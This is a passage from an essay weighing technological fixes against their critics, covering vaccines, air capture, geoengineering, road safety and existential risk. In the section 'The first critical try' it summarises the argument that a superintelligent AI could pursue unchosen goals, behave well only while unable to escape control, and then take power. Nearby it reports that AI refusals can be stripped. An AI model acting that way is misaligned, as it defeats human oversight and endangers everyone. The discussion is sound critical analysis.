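Vaccines satisfy all three. A dose contains nearly everything needed to make a child immune, so an overworked nurse in a badly run clinic can protect a child almost as well as the best hospital. People can see whether it works, because vaccinated children stop catching the disease. The standard core is the vaccine itself, which grew out of folk wisdom more than two centuries ago and which researchers have improved ever since. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes the essay's remark that vaccines succeed despite "a notoriously dysfunctional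 health care system".

Teaching children to read satisfies none of the rules. A textbook's effect depends on the teacher, the child and the home, and people disagree about how to measure it. There is no standard method that everyone uses and improves. Sarewitz and Nelson said there was no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century. They thought progress becomes much harder when people have to apply knowledge through training, incentives and organisation.

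Problems that engineering can't fix may be harder to solve, but they are not necessarily impossible. In 2013 Mississippi passed a law that changed how its schools taught reading. The state retrained teachers in phonics, sent coaches to weak schools and held back eight- and nine-year-olds who couldn't yet read. Its ten-year-olds rose from 49th among the states in a national reading test to 9th in 2024. Holding weak readers back probably accounts for some of that rise, because they are older when they sit the test, but it is unlikely to explain such a large one.

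Vaccines are also a less certain success than the essay suggests. After four decades of research there is still none against HIV, so the rules apply to particular vaccines rather than to vaccines in general. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2021, Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar", and contrasted them with masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the fit, the room and the wearer's behaviour. He also thought vaccines were so effective that they could overcome politics. But a vaccine can make people immune only if they agree to take it. Within months of the article, Covid vaccination in the United States had divided along party lines, and in 2025 the country had more measles cases than in any year for about three decades.

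In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, the economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz conclude that meeting the rules doesn't guarantee progress and that inventors sometimes succeed without meeting them. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory and no standard core to build on. The economists recommend the rules for ruling out unpromising research, and propose a formula that combines experts' scores on each rule into a number between 0 and 1. A technology that fails any one rule completely gets 0. A panel of experts using this formula would have given Volta's research a 0, so a government that used it should probably keep some money for projects that fail the test.

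### Capturing carbon dioxide from the air

Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change and concluded that research should concentrate on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, rather than on low-carbon energy. Such a machine removes the gas that causes the warming, wherever it came from. Engineers can weigh what it captures, and submarine crews had used similar chemistry for decades. But replacing the world's power stations, cars and furnaces would require nearly all their owners to cooperate.

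Since then, low-carbon energy has made much more progress than carbon removal. Crawford reports in *We should install a thermostat on the Earth* (The Roots of Progress) that solar power prices have fallen by 90 per cent since 2010, and that solar generation has doubled roughly every three years since 2014. Capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air still costs $250 to $600. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a scientific assessment, estimated that all novel methods together removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year, while people emitted about 40 billion. A government that had followed the essay's advice would have neglected the more useful technology.

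Sarewitz and Nelson reached their conclusion by comparing a single machine with a whole energy system, so their rules may not be to blame. A solar panel, taken alone, has a standard core, the silicon cell, and a simple measure of success, the cost per watt. Air capture on a useful scale would also need a system, with pipelines, storage sites and inspectors, and someone to pay for it. People who get vaccinated protect themselves, but a company that buries a tonne of carbon dioxide receives almost none of the benefit. Like Hardin's herders, it has no reason to act for the group unless a rule or a subsidy gives it one.

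Experts still disagree about whether to keep pursuing direct air capture. Romm (2023), in *Why direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS) is not scalable*, argues that nobody will be able to expand the technology enough, and calls "net zero" a dangerous myth. Project Drawdown's *Deploy Direct Air Capture* rates it "Not Recommended", partly because companies could use it as a reason to delay cutting emissions. RMI's *Make or break for direct air capture* accepts that the gap between today's plants and what the world would need by 2050 is immense, but says it would be complacent not to try to close it. RMI thought the outcome would depend on innovation in the 2020s. With most of the decade gone, the doubters have the better evidence, though that evidence doesn't justify abandoning the research.

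### Rebound

A fix can also work as its designers promised and still achieve less than they hoped. Suppose a family insulates its house so that the same warmth takes 30 per cent less gas. If they used 100 units before, they should now save 30. But heating has become cheaper, so they warm the spare bedroom too, which takes 12 units, and they save only 18. Economists call this a rebound of 40 per cent, since 12 is 40 per cent of 30.

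The idea of rebound goes back to Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because the engines became worth using for more things. A rebound that large, over 100 per cent of the expected saving, is unusual. For household heating and driving, most estimates are below 30 per cent. But families also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues found that across a whole economy, rebound may cancel more than half of the expected saving.

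Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. A family that used to heat only one room benefits from heating the others. But a government that needs emissions to fall by 30 per cent won't achieve that this way, because the fix didn't change people's wants or the price of gas, which Weinberg considered its great advantage. A tax that kept heating as expensive as before would prevent most of the rebound. A cleaner source of heat would make the rebound less of a problem, since using more of it would do little harm. Rebound is therefore a good argument against relying on efficiency alone, but a weak one against clean energy.

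### The treadmill

A more general objection is that each fix creates the problem that the next one has to solve. In 1900 engineers reversed the flow of the Chicago River to carry the city's sewage away from Lake Michigan, the source of its drinking water. Their canal joined the Great Lakes to the Mississippi basin. In the 1960s and 1970s, fish farmers and government agencies brought Asian carp to the American South, partly to control weeds and algae without chemicals. The carp escaped and spread up the Mississippi, and army engineers now run electric barriers in the canal to keep them out of the lakes. Elizabeth Kolbert's book *Under a White Sky*, reviewed in The New Atlantis, covers the scientists fighting the carp and others trying to hold the Mississippi in its channel, save the Great Barrier Reef and control the climate.

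Deutsch and Crawford would reply that the new problem may be better than the old one. It clearly was in Chicago, where typhoid killed nearly 2,000 people in 1891. Very few residents would accept that again to get rid of the fish.

The reply fails when the new problem is worse than the old one. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking wastes fuel and damages engines, but the lead damaged children's brains for decades. Ethanol would also have stopped the knocking. The reply also assumes that the old and new problems affect the same people. Chicago was better off once its sewage flowed towards the Mississippi, but the river supplied St Louis with drinking water, so Missouri went to court to stop the flow and lost.

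Some fixes, including some proposals for cooling the planet, also commit people to maintaining them indefinitely, while the harm from stopping keeps growing. By contrast, a city can switch off its carp barrier after fifty years and be no worse off than if it had never built one.

### Controlling the climate

Crawford's proposal for a thermostat rests on the principle that "Anything that matters to humans should be under our control". He cites estimates that four degrees of warming would make the world economy between 1 and 23 per cent smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise be. Because these forecasts are so uncertain, he wants a system that people can adjust as they learn more, rather than a fixed target.

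He argues that this is practical because the necessary changes are small compared with the natural flows. In the first decade of this century, people added about 33 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air each year, while natural processes added 727 billion and removed nearly all of the combined total. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and keeps only about 300 terawatts as extra heat. He would remove carbon dioxide from the air and reflect a little more sunlight back into space.

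By Crawford's figures, today's air-capture machines use 1,600 to 4,400 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide. Removing 33 billion tonnes a year would take between 6 and 17 terawatts, when the whole world uses about 20. He puts the cost at $10 trillion to $20 trillion a year, which he accepts is too expensive. He prefers grinding up rocks such as olivine, which react with carbon dioxide and lock it away, perhaps for $10 a tonne. But a tonne of olivine absorbs only 1.25 tonnes of the gas, so people would have to mine and crush about 26 billion tonnes of rock a year, roughly three times the weight of the coal they mine annually.

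Reflecting sunlight would be much cheaper. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for over a year. On Crawford's assumptions, using balloons to cancel the excess heating from all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since the Industrial Revolution would cost about $2.5 billion a year, a tiny sum for the purpose. His own figure is $634 million a year, but that would buy only 1.8 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, enough to balance the 300 terawatts that the Earth is currently gaining and roughly hold the temperature where it is. The full effect of the added carbon dioxide is nearly four times as large, but the Earth has already warmed enough to radiate most of that heat away.

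The proposal is tempting because it costs little, but most of the case against it is not about cost. Project Drawdown's *Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* objects that aerosols only mask the warming, because the carbon dioxide stays in the air, where it also continues to acidify the oceans. The particles fall out within about two years, so they have to be replaced continually. If replacement stopped after fifty years of further emissions, most of the masked warming would arrive within about a decade. Crawford replies that people would also be in trouble if the power grid failed, and that they respond by making the grid reliable. But the shock from stopping aerosol injection grows with every year that emissions continue, whereas a grid failure does not get worse the longer the grid has run. Spare balloons would help after an accident, but not if governments disagreed about whether to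 continue.

Crawford says openly that he isn't trying to solve the political problem of who sets the thermostat. He notes that communities have shared control of rivers, but never of anything as large as a planet. Leaving this problem unsolved is a big omission because the aerosols fail Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule. Scientists could measure the cooling, but countries, especially any that lost rain, would disagree about whether it was a success. They would also find it hard to prove what had caused a particular drought.

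Readers of The Roots of Progress questioned the principle too. One asked whether people should also control the millions of other species on the planet, and Crawford answered, "We control the ones that matter to us." Another pointed out that total control often costs more than tolerating some inconvenience. Cities in the American South, for example, close for their few days of light snow instead of buying ploughs. Crawford agreed that the right plan usually combines several approaches. That is sensible, but it means something can matter to people without being worth controlling.

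The recent evidence is mostly about politics. Harvard researchers abandoned a small stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering that year and Florida followed in 2025, while a British government agency began funding research that includes small outdoor trials. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that carbon removal has also met resistance from both ends of American politics. Some evidence about the physics has come by accident. Project Drawdown cites modelling studies suggesting that warming has recently sped up partly because East Asian countries cut air pollution, which removed reflective particles from the air.

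Weinberg would probably say that the aerosols give people more time. That helps only if they use it to cut emissions, and their record is poor. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson trace a series of promised technologies since the 1980s, from nuclear power to carbon removal, and argue that these promises helped governments put off action. *Carbon Removal Is No Quick Fix*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that most scenarios used by the UN's climate panel assume thousands of plants that burn crops for energy and bury the carbon, although this technology was still at an early stage. Herman and Sovacool (2024) likewise find a gap between what policymakers expect of such technologies and how the technologies perform.

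None of this proves that governments would have acted faster without the promises. Crawford compares the worry to refusing seat belts because they might make drivers careless, and experiments on whether people relax in this way partly support him. But a driver wearing a seat belt can still slow down later, and the belt doesn't make a later crash worse. Research on aerosols seems well worth the money, since governments may one day be desperate enough to use them. Using them while emissions are still rising would mean betting that a later government will clean up, a political outcome that no engineer can guarantee.

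### Road safety and social solutions

Crawford answers the objection by arguing that solutions don't have to be technical, using road safety as his example. It is a good test because Weinberg used it to argue the opposite. He praised the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's observation that building a safer car is a quicker and probably surer way to reduce deaths than teaching people to drive carefully.

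In the early 1920s about 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 1966, when Weinberg was writing, the rate had fallen to 5.5, and it is now a little over 1.2. The fall to 5.5 came before the federal government set any safety standards for cars, so better roads, driver licensing, medical care and experience must explain much of it.

Nader's safer car accounts for a good part of the later fall. Charles Kahane of the American road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety devices had saved about 614,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Devices such as collapsible steering columns and air bags, most of which work without the driver doing anything, saved nearly half of these. Seat belts saved the other 330,000, and they work only if people wear them. American law required carmakers to fit belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven used them.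 The engineering was in place some fifteen years before states began to make wearing belts compulsory, starting with New York in 1984. Now about nine in ten people wear them.

Weinberg thought that if people insisted on driving drunk, engineers should build cars in which they could crash safely. Campaigners and legislators did not accept that drunk driving was inevitable. Drunk-driving deaths in the United States fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 12,400 in 2023, while the distance people drove doubled. Safer cars contributed, but so did tougher laws, a higher drinking age and people becoming less tolerant of friends who drove drunk. Swedes can buy much the same cars as Americans, but Americans are more than twice as likely to die in a crash for each mile they travel. Most of that gap must come from differences in speeds, road design, drinking and seat-belt use.

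So social solutions can work, and the claim that engineering can fix only some kinds of problem doesn't refute Crawford's definition of solutionism. But if the definition includes social solutions, it excludes hardly anyone. Hardin, who wanted to limit births by law, acknowledged a problem and vigorously pursued a solution. So did the people of Cincinnati who petitioned for speed limiters in cars. If any response counts as a solution, telling people to be solutionists is close to telling them to do whatever works.

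In practice, Crawford asks more specifically that people solve the problem without giving up the activity that causes it. He says his climate chapter is meant to show that people can deal with climate change by moving forward with technology and industry, "not by rolling them back". He calls energy use "non-negotiable", and rejects even slowing its growth by making energy more expensive. A carbon tax, one of the legal solutions economists recommend most often, does that while fossil fuels dominate. This makes his view distinctive but much narrower than his definition, because it rules out some social solutions before anyone has compared them with the technical ones.

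He may be right about energy, since poor countries need much more of it. But that is a judgment about the value of one activity, and it doesn't carry over to others. Many cities have saved lives by lowering speed limits and closing streets to cars. Someone who had ruled out restricting driving from the start would have missed those solutions.

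## The objection that some risks allow no second attempt

American roads became safer partly because people could study each year's crashes and prevent some of the next year's. Most safety measures, including the testing of electrical goods and drugs, came about in this way. But an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to study it, or nobody who could still use the lesson.

The objection is that people may not solve some problems in time. Someone who makes it can agree with Deutsch that every problem is soluble in principle. A solution that people would find on their third attempt doesn't help them if the first failure kills them all.

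The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom pointed out that people learned to handle risk from poisonous foods, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, which have happened many times and always left enough survivors to adjust. They have had no such practice with existential risks. He thinks there were probably no significant ones before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a large comet or asteroid hitting Earth.

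Nick Bostrom counts the first atomic test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that people created. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about six megatons, and at most eight. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls it lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong and not the earlier one.

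Predicting a bomb's yield was harder than showing that it would not ignite the atmosphere, because the second task needed only a wide margin of safety rather than an accurate figure. But the physicists could correct their figures for lithium and carry on, whereas a mistake about the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe in every period, which could be a decade or a century. The chance of surviving 20 periods is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For 100 periods it is about 37 per cent, and for 500 it is less than 1 per cent.

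If people halve the risk each period, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, the risks never add up to more than 2 per cent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98 per cent. If they leave the risk at 1 per cent for the first 20 periods before starting to halve it, the chance is about 81 per cent.

The risk also has to fall quickly enough. If it fell from 1 per cent per period to half of 1 per cent, then a third, then a quarter and so on, it would approach zero, but the sum of the risks would still grow without limit and a catastrophe would eventually come. That could take an extremely long time, since the chance of surviving the first 100 periods would be about 95 per cent.

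Solutionists and their critics can both accept these sums. They disagree about whether people can cut the risk without suffering the disaster first.

People have sometimes acted to reduce a risk after a near miss, without suffering the catastrophe first. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, though some scholars think the risk was always very low. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate faster. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. Bostrom calls the disarmament limited, and the remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people, but governments made the cuts without first fighting a nuclear war. But relying on near misses to learn is dangerous. A world that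 went through three crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, would have only about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, so they can't put a ball back. Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

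In his main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If the easy method had worked, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep it secret, but other physicists would have found it sooner or later. Governments could never have confiscated all the glass and batteries, so the very few people who want to destroy a city could have done so.

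According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the world as it is now, in which states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

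He describes four types of vulnerability, each with its own example:

- **Easy nukes (type 1).** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it.
- **Safe first strike (type 2a).** Powerful states have an incentive to cause the destruction. During the Cold War neither superpower could expect to sink all the other's missile submarines, so neither could attack without suffering retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, fear of being second could have started a war.
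- **Worse global warming (type 2b).** A great many people each gain a little from a slightly harmful act, like Hardin's herders, and together they ruin the planet.
- **Surprising strangelets (type 0).** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people destroy civilisation by accident. An experiment in particle physics might convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but the calculation could contain a mistake.

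Only the hidden accident necessarily rules out a second attempt. In the "easy nukes" scenario, people would lose cities one at a time, and Bostrom expects strong public support for extreme measures after the first few. Devastation, as he defines it, could also leave up to 85 per cent of people alive to learn from it. Much of his paper is therefore about whether societies could react fast enough after a first disaster, which is a serious question but a weaker objection than the claim that no second attempt is possible.

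Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects halting all invention because he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he thinks researchers should avoid looking for cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers and should work on detecting disease outbreaks.

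He doesn't expect much from improving people's motives. If a new weapon could let each user kill anywhere from a million people to the whole world, the number of users needed to ruin civilisation could vary by about four powers of ten. Halving the number of people willing to use it covers only about a third of one power of ten, so it would prevent the disaster in roughly one case in thirteen. This fits his estimate that halving would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

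That leaves far more effective policing and far stronger global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Some institution would also need the power to make every state take part. He argues against waiting for a black ball to appear before building any of this, because the surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result within days of its publication.

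Bostrom does not say that governments should build the panopticon, all things considered. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He also admits that the system would make tyranny easier, and a permanent world tyranny could meet his definition of an existential catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the discussion site Progress Forum, argues that a state with such powers would have to crush dissent to keep them, and that states have already killed people on a massive scale. This is a strong objection to the panopticon, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's smaller proposals, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving the manufacture of DNA to a few closely monitored companies.

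### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence of harm causes problems even when nobody's survival is at stake. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

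Leaded petrol is a fairly good example. In the 1920s carmakers could still have switched to ethanol, but the doctors who warned about lead had little evidence about the effects of low doses. By the time American regulators began to phase out lead in the 1970s, refineries and engines depended on it. The regulators did not completely ban it from fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

Collingridge recommended introducing technologies gradually rather than banning them until someone proves them safe. He also advised keeping them flexible and choosing those whose mistakes are easy to find and correct. For example, a town can try a dozen electric buses before it replaces the whole fleet. Nobody could correct an existential catastrophe afterwards, but his advice could still work if small failures resembled large ones closely enough for people to learn from them.

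### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, believe that with superintelligent AI they would not. By superintelligence they mean an AI that is better than any human at almost every mental task. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves as they want in training, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue in new conditions.
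2. The system will therefore probably have goals that nobody chose. For almost any such goals, a superintelligence would achieve more by taking resources that people need and by preventing them from interfering.
3. Developers can test and correct a system only while it is too weak to overpower humanity. Their methods must then work on one that is strong enough.

The first critical try is the first time developers run an AI system powerful enough for a failure to kill everyone. Earlier tests can't fully reproduce it. A system with no chance of escaping control may behave well whatever its goals are, and nobody can safely give it a real chance to see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching space probes, which are often lost despite careful testing because engineers can't reach them to make repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to halt the development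 of superintelligence.

Many AI researchers reply that systems improve gradually, so developers will see and correct failures in systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. This would help a great deal if the weaker systems failed in the same way as the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only one important difference between the two, and a plausible one is that only the dangerous systems would have an opportunity to take control.

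People sometimes succeed without a second attempt, however. Astronauts corrected the Hubble Space Telescope's faulty mirror after it reached orbit in 1990, but the James Webb Space Telescope was going too far away for repairs. NASA counted 344 parts or steps that could each ruin the mission if they failed. The telescope unfolded correctly in January 2022, but it had launched about fourteen years later than NASA first planned, and its engineers understood mirrors and hinges very well. AI developers understand their systems much less well and are competing to be first. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that nobody would get a second attempt, but their case that the first attempt would almost certainly fail is weaker.

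### Safety work that could add to the danger

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that even a superintelligence that did exactly what its users asked could be disastrous. He expects that people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Superintelligence would probably hasten the discovery by speeding up science in general. Nielsen thinks the most important factor is how much power the AI gives its user or itself. An obedient system that could help a hospital could also help a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that would kill nearly everyone.

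Developers could train the system to refuse such requests, but Nielsen has since answered that useful and dangerous knowledge are too closely related to separate. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Researchers can also discover a weapon by accident. Bostrom described how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Nielsen thinks that people who want an AI without refusals will be able to remove them. He also thinks that much work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, speeds up progress towards the dangerous capabilities.

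Much of this argument depends on whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen says that he doesn't argue for this in detail, and that physicists and chemists may believe it more readily than economists because they have a better sense of what the physical world could contain. He also accepts that some recipes might have a defence, while others, which he calls dominant, would be extremely difficult to defend against. A trustworthy AI would be very useful for designing defences. His argument therefore works better as a warning that alignment alone isn't enough than as a reason to stop working on it.

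In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue against safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. Refusing would be better, because she would break a few bones instead of dying. Similarly, they argue, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and its failures do more harm as it becomes more powerful, a safety measure that only postpones the failure makes the failure worse.

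The argument can hold even when it is somewhat uncertain whether the system will fail. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, an AI will soon cause an accident that kills 10,000 people. With the measure, any accident will come later and kill a million. Considering deaths alone, the measure is worth having only if it has more than a 99 per cent chance of preventing the later accident.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to meet such a standard. Every precaution depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random, just as it is easier to make ripples in a pond than to smooth them out. Even if safety improved as fast as danger grew on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and each lapse would do more harm as the systems grew more powerful. They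 don't extend the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. The most doubtful premise is about what happens after the small accident. Refusing the chalk protects the climber only if she can't get higher without it or if she gives up climbing. An AI company could repair the fault and build a more powerful system the next year. The early accident would save lives in the long run only if people learned enough from it to change course, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people can learn fast enough. But they are right that some precautions hide a growing danger. For decades, American foresters put out every small fire, which let dead wood build up and made later fires much harder to control.

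### The danger of stopping

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that if people stopped inventing things to avoid the dangers of new technology, they would be defenceless against other dangers, including asteroids, new diseases and threats nobody has foreseen. Crawford opposes a general slowdown for the same reason. Deutsch thinks past civilisations that collapsed could have saved themselves if they had known more.

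In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller questions whether the danger is so great. He argues that people lack the power to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and that they can recover from the errors they make in the normal course of science. People have recovered from every such error so far, but if one had killed everyone, no one would be left to discuss it.

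*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* is consistent with the kind of reply Deutsch gives to Bostrom's urn. If every black ball has an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, faster progress shortens the time people face the danger without one. For example, suppose a new weapon has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe until researchers find a defence. The total risk is about 40 per cent if they take ten years, but about 23 per cent if they work twice as fast.

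Speed doesn't help if the catastrophe happens the first time someone tries the technology, and it makes things worse if people mainly need time to negotiate a treaty or study the danger. The essay also argues that each dangerous technology almost certainly has an antidote because beneficial technologies far outnumber dangerous ones. But having many medicines doesn't guarantee that one treats a particular disease. The essay is more convincing about the difficulty of slowing only the dangerous technologies. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, the companies that wanted it for nuclear power would probably obey, while North Korea would not.

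Deutsch is right about a permanent halt to progress, but Bostrom agrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt only one technology. The reply is much weaker against a delay in a single field. Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. At that rate, the chance of a collision during a fifty-year delay is about 1 in 10,000, and most such collisions would not cause extinction. If the delay reduced the risk from one dangerous technology from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would remove ten times as much risk as the collisions could add.

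A delay might also hold up defences against engineered diseases and wars, which are more likely than asteroid strikes, and it would hold up medical treatments. Bostrom concedes that someone who cares mainly about people alive today, many of whom will die of ageing during a long delay, could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

### Asilomar

Crawford, who does not think trial and error should apply to existential risks, replies that people have begun to anticipate dangers instead of waiting for accidents. He adds in *Towards a philosophy of safety* that they need to do this more as technology becomes more powerful. His best example is the 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar, California.

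In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the risks. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They sorted experiments by risk and set precautions for each level, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For the riskier work they also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, based its official guidelines of 1976 on their recommendations.

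The biologists stopped before anyone was harmed, then found a way to learn about the risks without a disaster. In a high-security laboratory, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found that the DNA in this form was much less infectious than the virus itself. As such evidence accumulated, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules, and genetic engineering flourished. This is good evidence against the claim that people act only after a disaster forces them to.

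The episode shows that the biologists had foresight, but it is much weaker evidence that precautions can prevent a catastrophe, because the experiments turned out to be far less dangerous than they had feared. The biologists could also test the danger on a few mice in a sealed laboratory and expect the result to hold elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers can't do the same.

The pause was also fairly easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product yet. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference at about the time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons organisation that later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

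Relying on the foresight of individual scientists has a similar weakness. *Towards a philosophy of safety* praises the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who thought of a way to spread a genetic change through a wild population and considered how someone might misuse it before telling even the head of his laboratory. But such foresight protects people only if every scientist who has such an idea is as careful. If each of 100 laboratories has an independent 1 per cent chance of ignoring a voluntary ban, the chance that at least one will ignore it is about 63 per cent.

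Crawford also cites a 2015 meeting on the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a successor to Asilomar. The 2015 participants strongly discouraged attempts to edit the genes of future children. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. His experiment threatened very few people, but a single laboratory working with one of Bostrom's black balls could cause a catastrophe.

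## What the history of solved and unsolved problems shows

Crawford's confidence that people will solve their next problem rests mainly on the problems they have already solved. A single solved problem proves that problems like it can be solved, but estimating how often people succeed, or how long they take, requires a set of cases that includes the failures.

Most collections of cases favour either solved problems or neglected ones. Crawford's chapter on solutionism covers electrical fires, poisonous drugs and smog, which he chose to honour the people who dealt with them. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collects hazards that governments ignored for too long. For example, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain didn't finish banning asbestos until 1999. Both accounts may be accurate, but cases chosen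 in these ways can't show how such problems usually turn out.

A fairer method is to start from the warnings and trace what happened after each one. Food shortages, smog, the ozone layer, leaded petrol, antibiotic resistance and nuclear waste all drew early public warnings from people who knew the subject. These six famous cases include problems that people have failed to solve, though they aren't a random sample.

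### Ehrlich's famine and Borlaug's wheat

In 1968, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, published *The Population Bomb*. The book opened by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The Ehrlichs doubted that India would ever feed itself. The conservationist William Vogt had given a similar warning about population in *Road to Survival* twenty years earlier.

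Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed several million people in the 1970s, but war and bad government caused many of those deaths. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, while the food supply per person has risen by roughly a quarter.

Much of the remedy already existed when the book came out. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, joined a Rockefeller Foundation programme in Mexico in 1944. He grew two generations of wheat a year, one in the highlands and one in the irrigated desert of the north-west, which halved the time needed to breed a new variety. Because he kept only plants that did well in both places, his wheat also suited many other countries. He first bred wheat that resisted stem rust, a fungus. But when heavily fertilised, the wheat grew so tall and top-heavy that it fell over, so in the 1950s he crossed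 it with a short variety from Japan, whose descendants could hold up the heavier grain. By 1963 Mexico's wheat harvest was six times its 1944 size.

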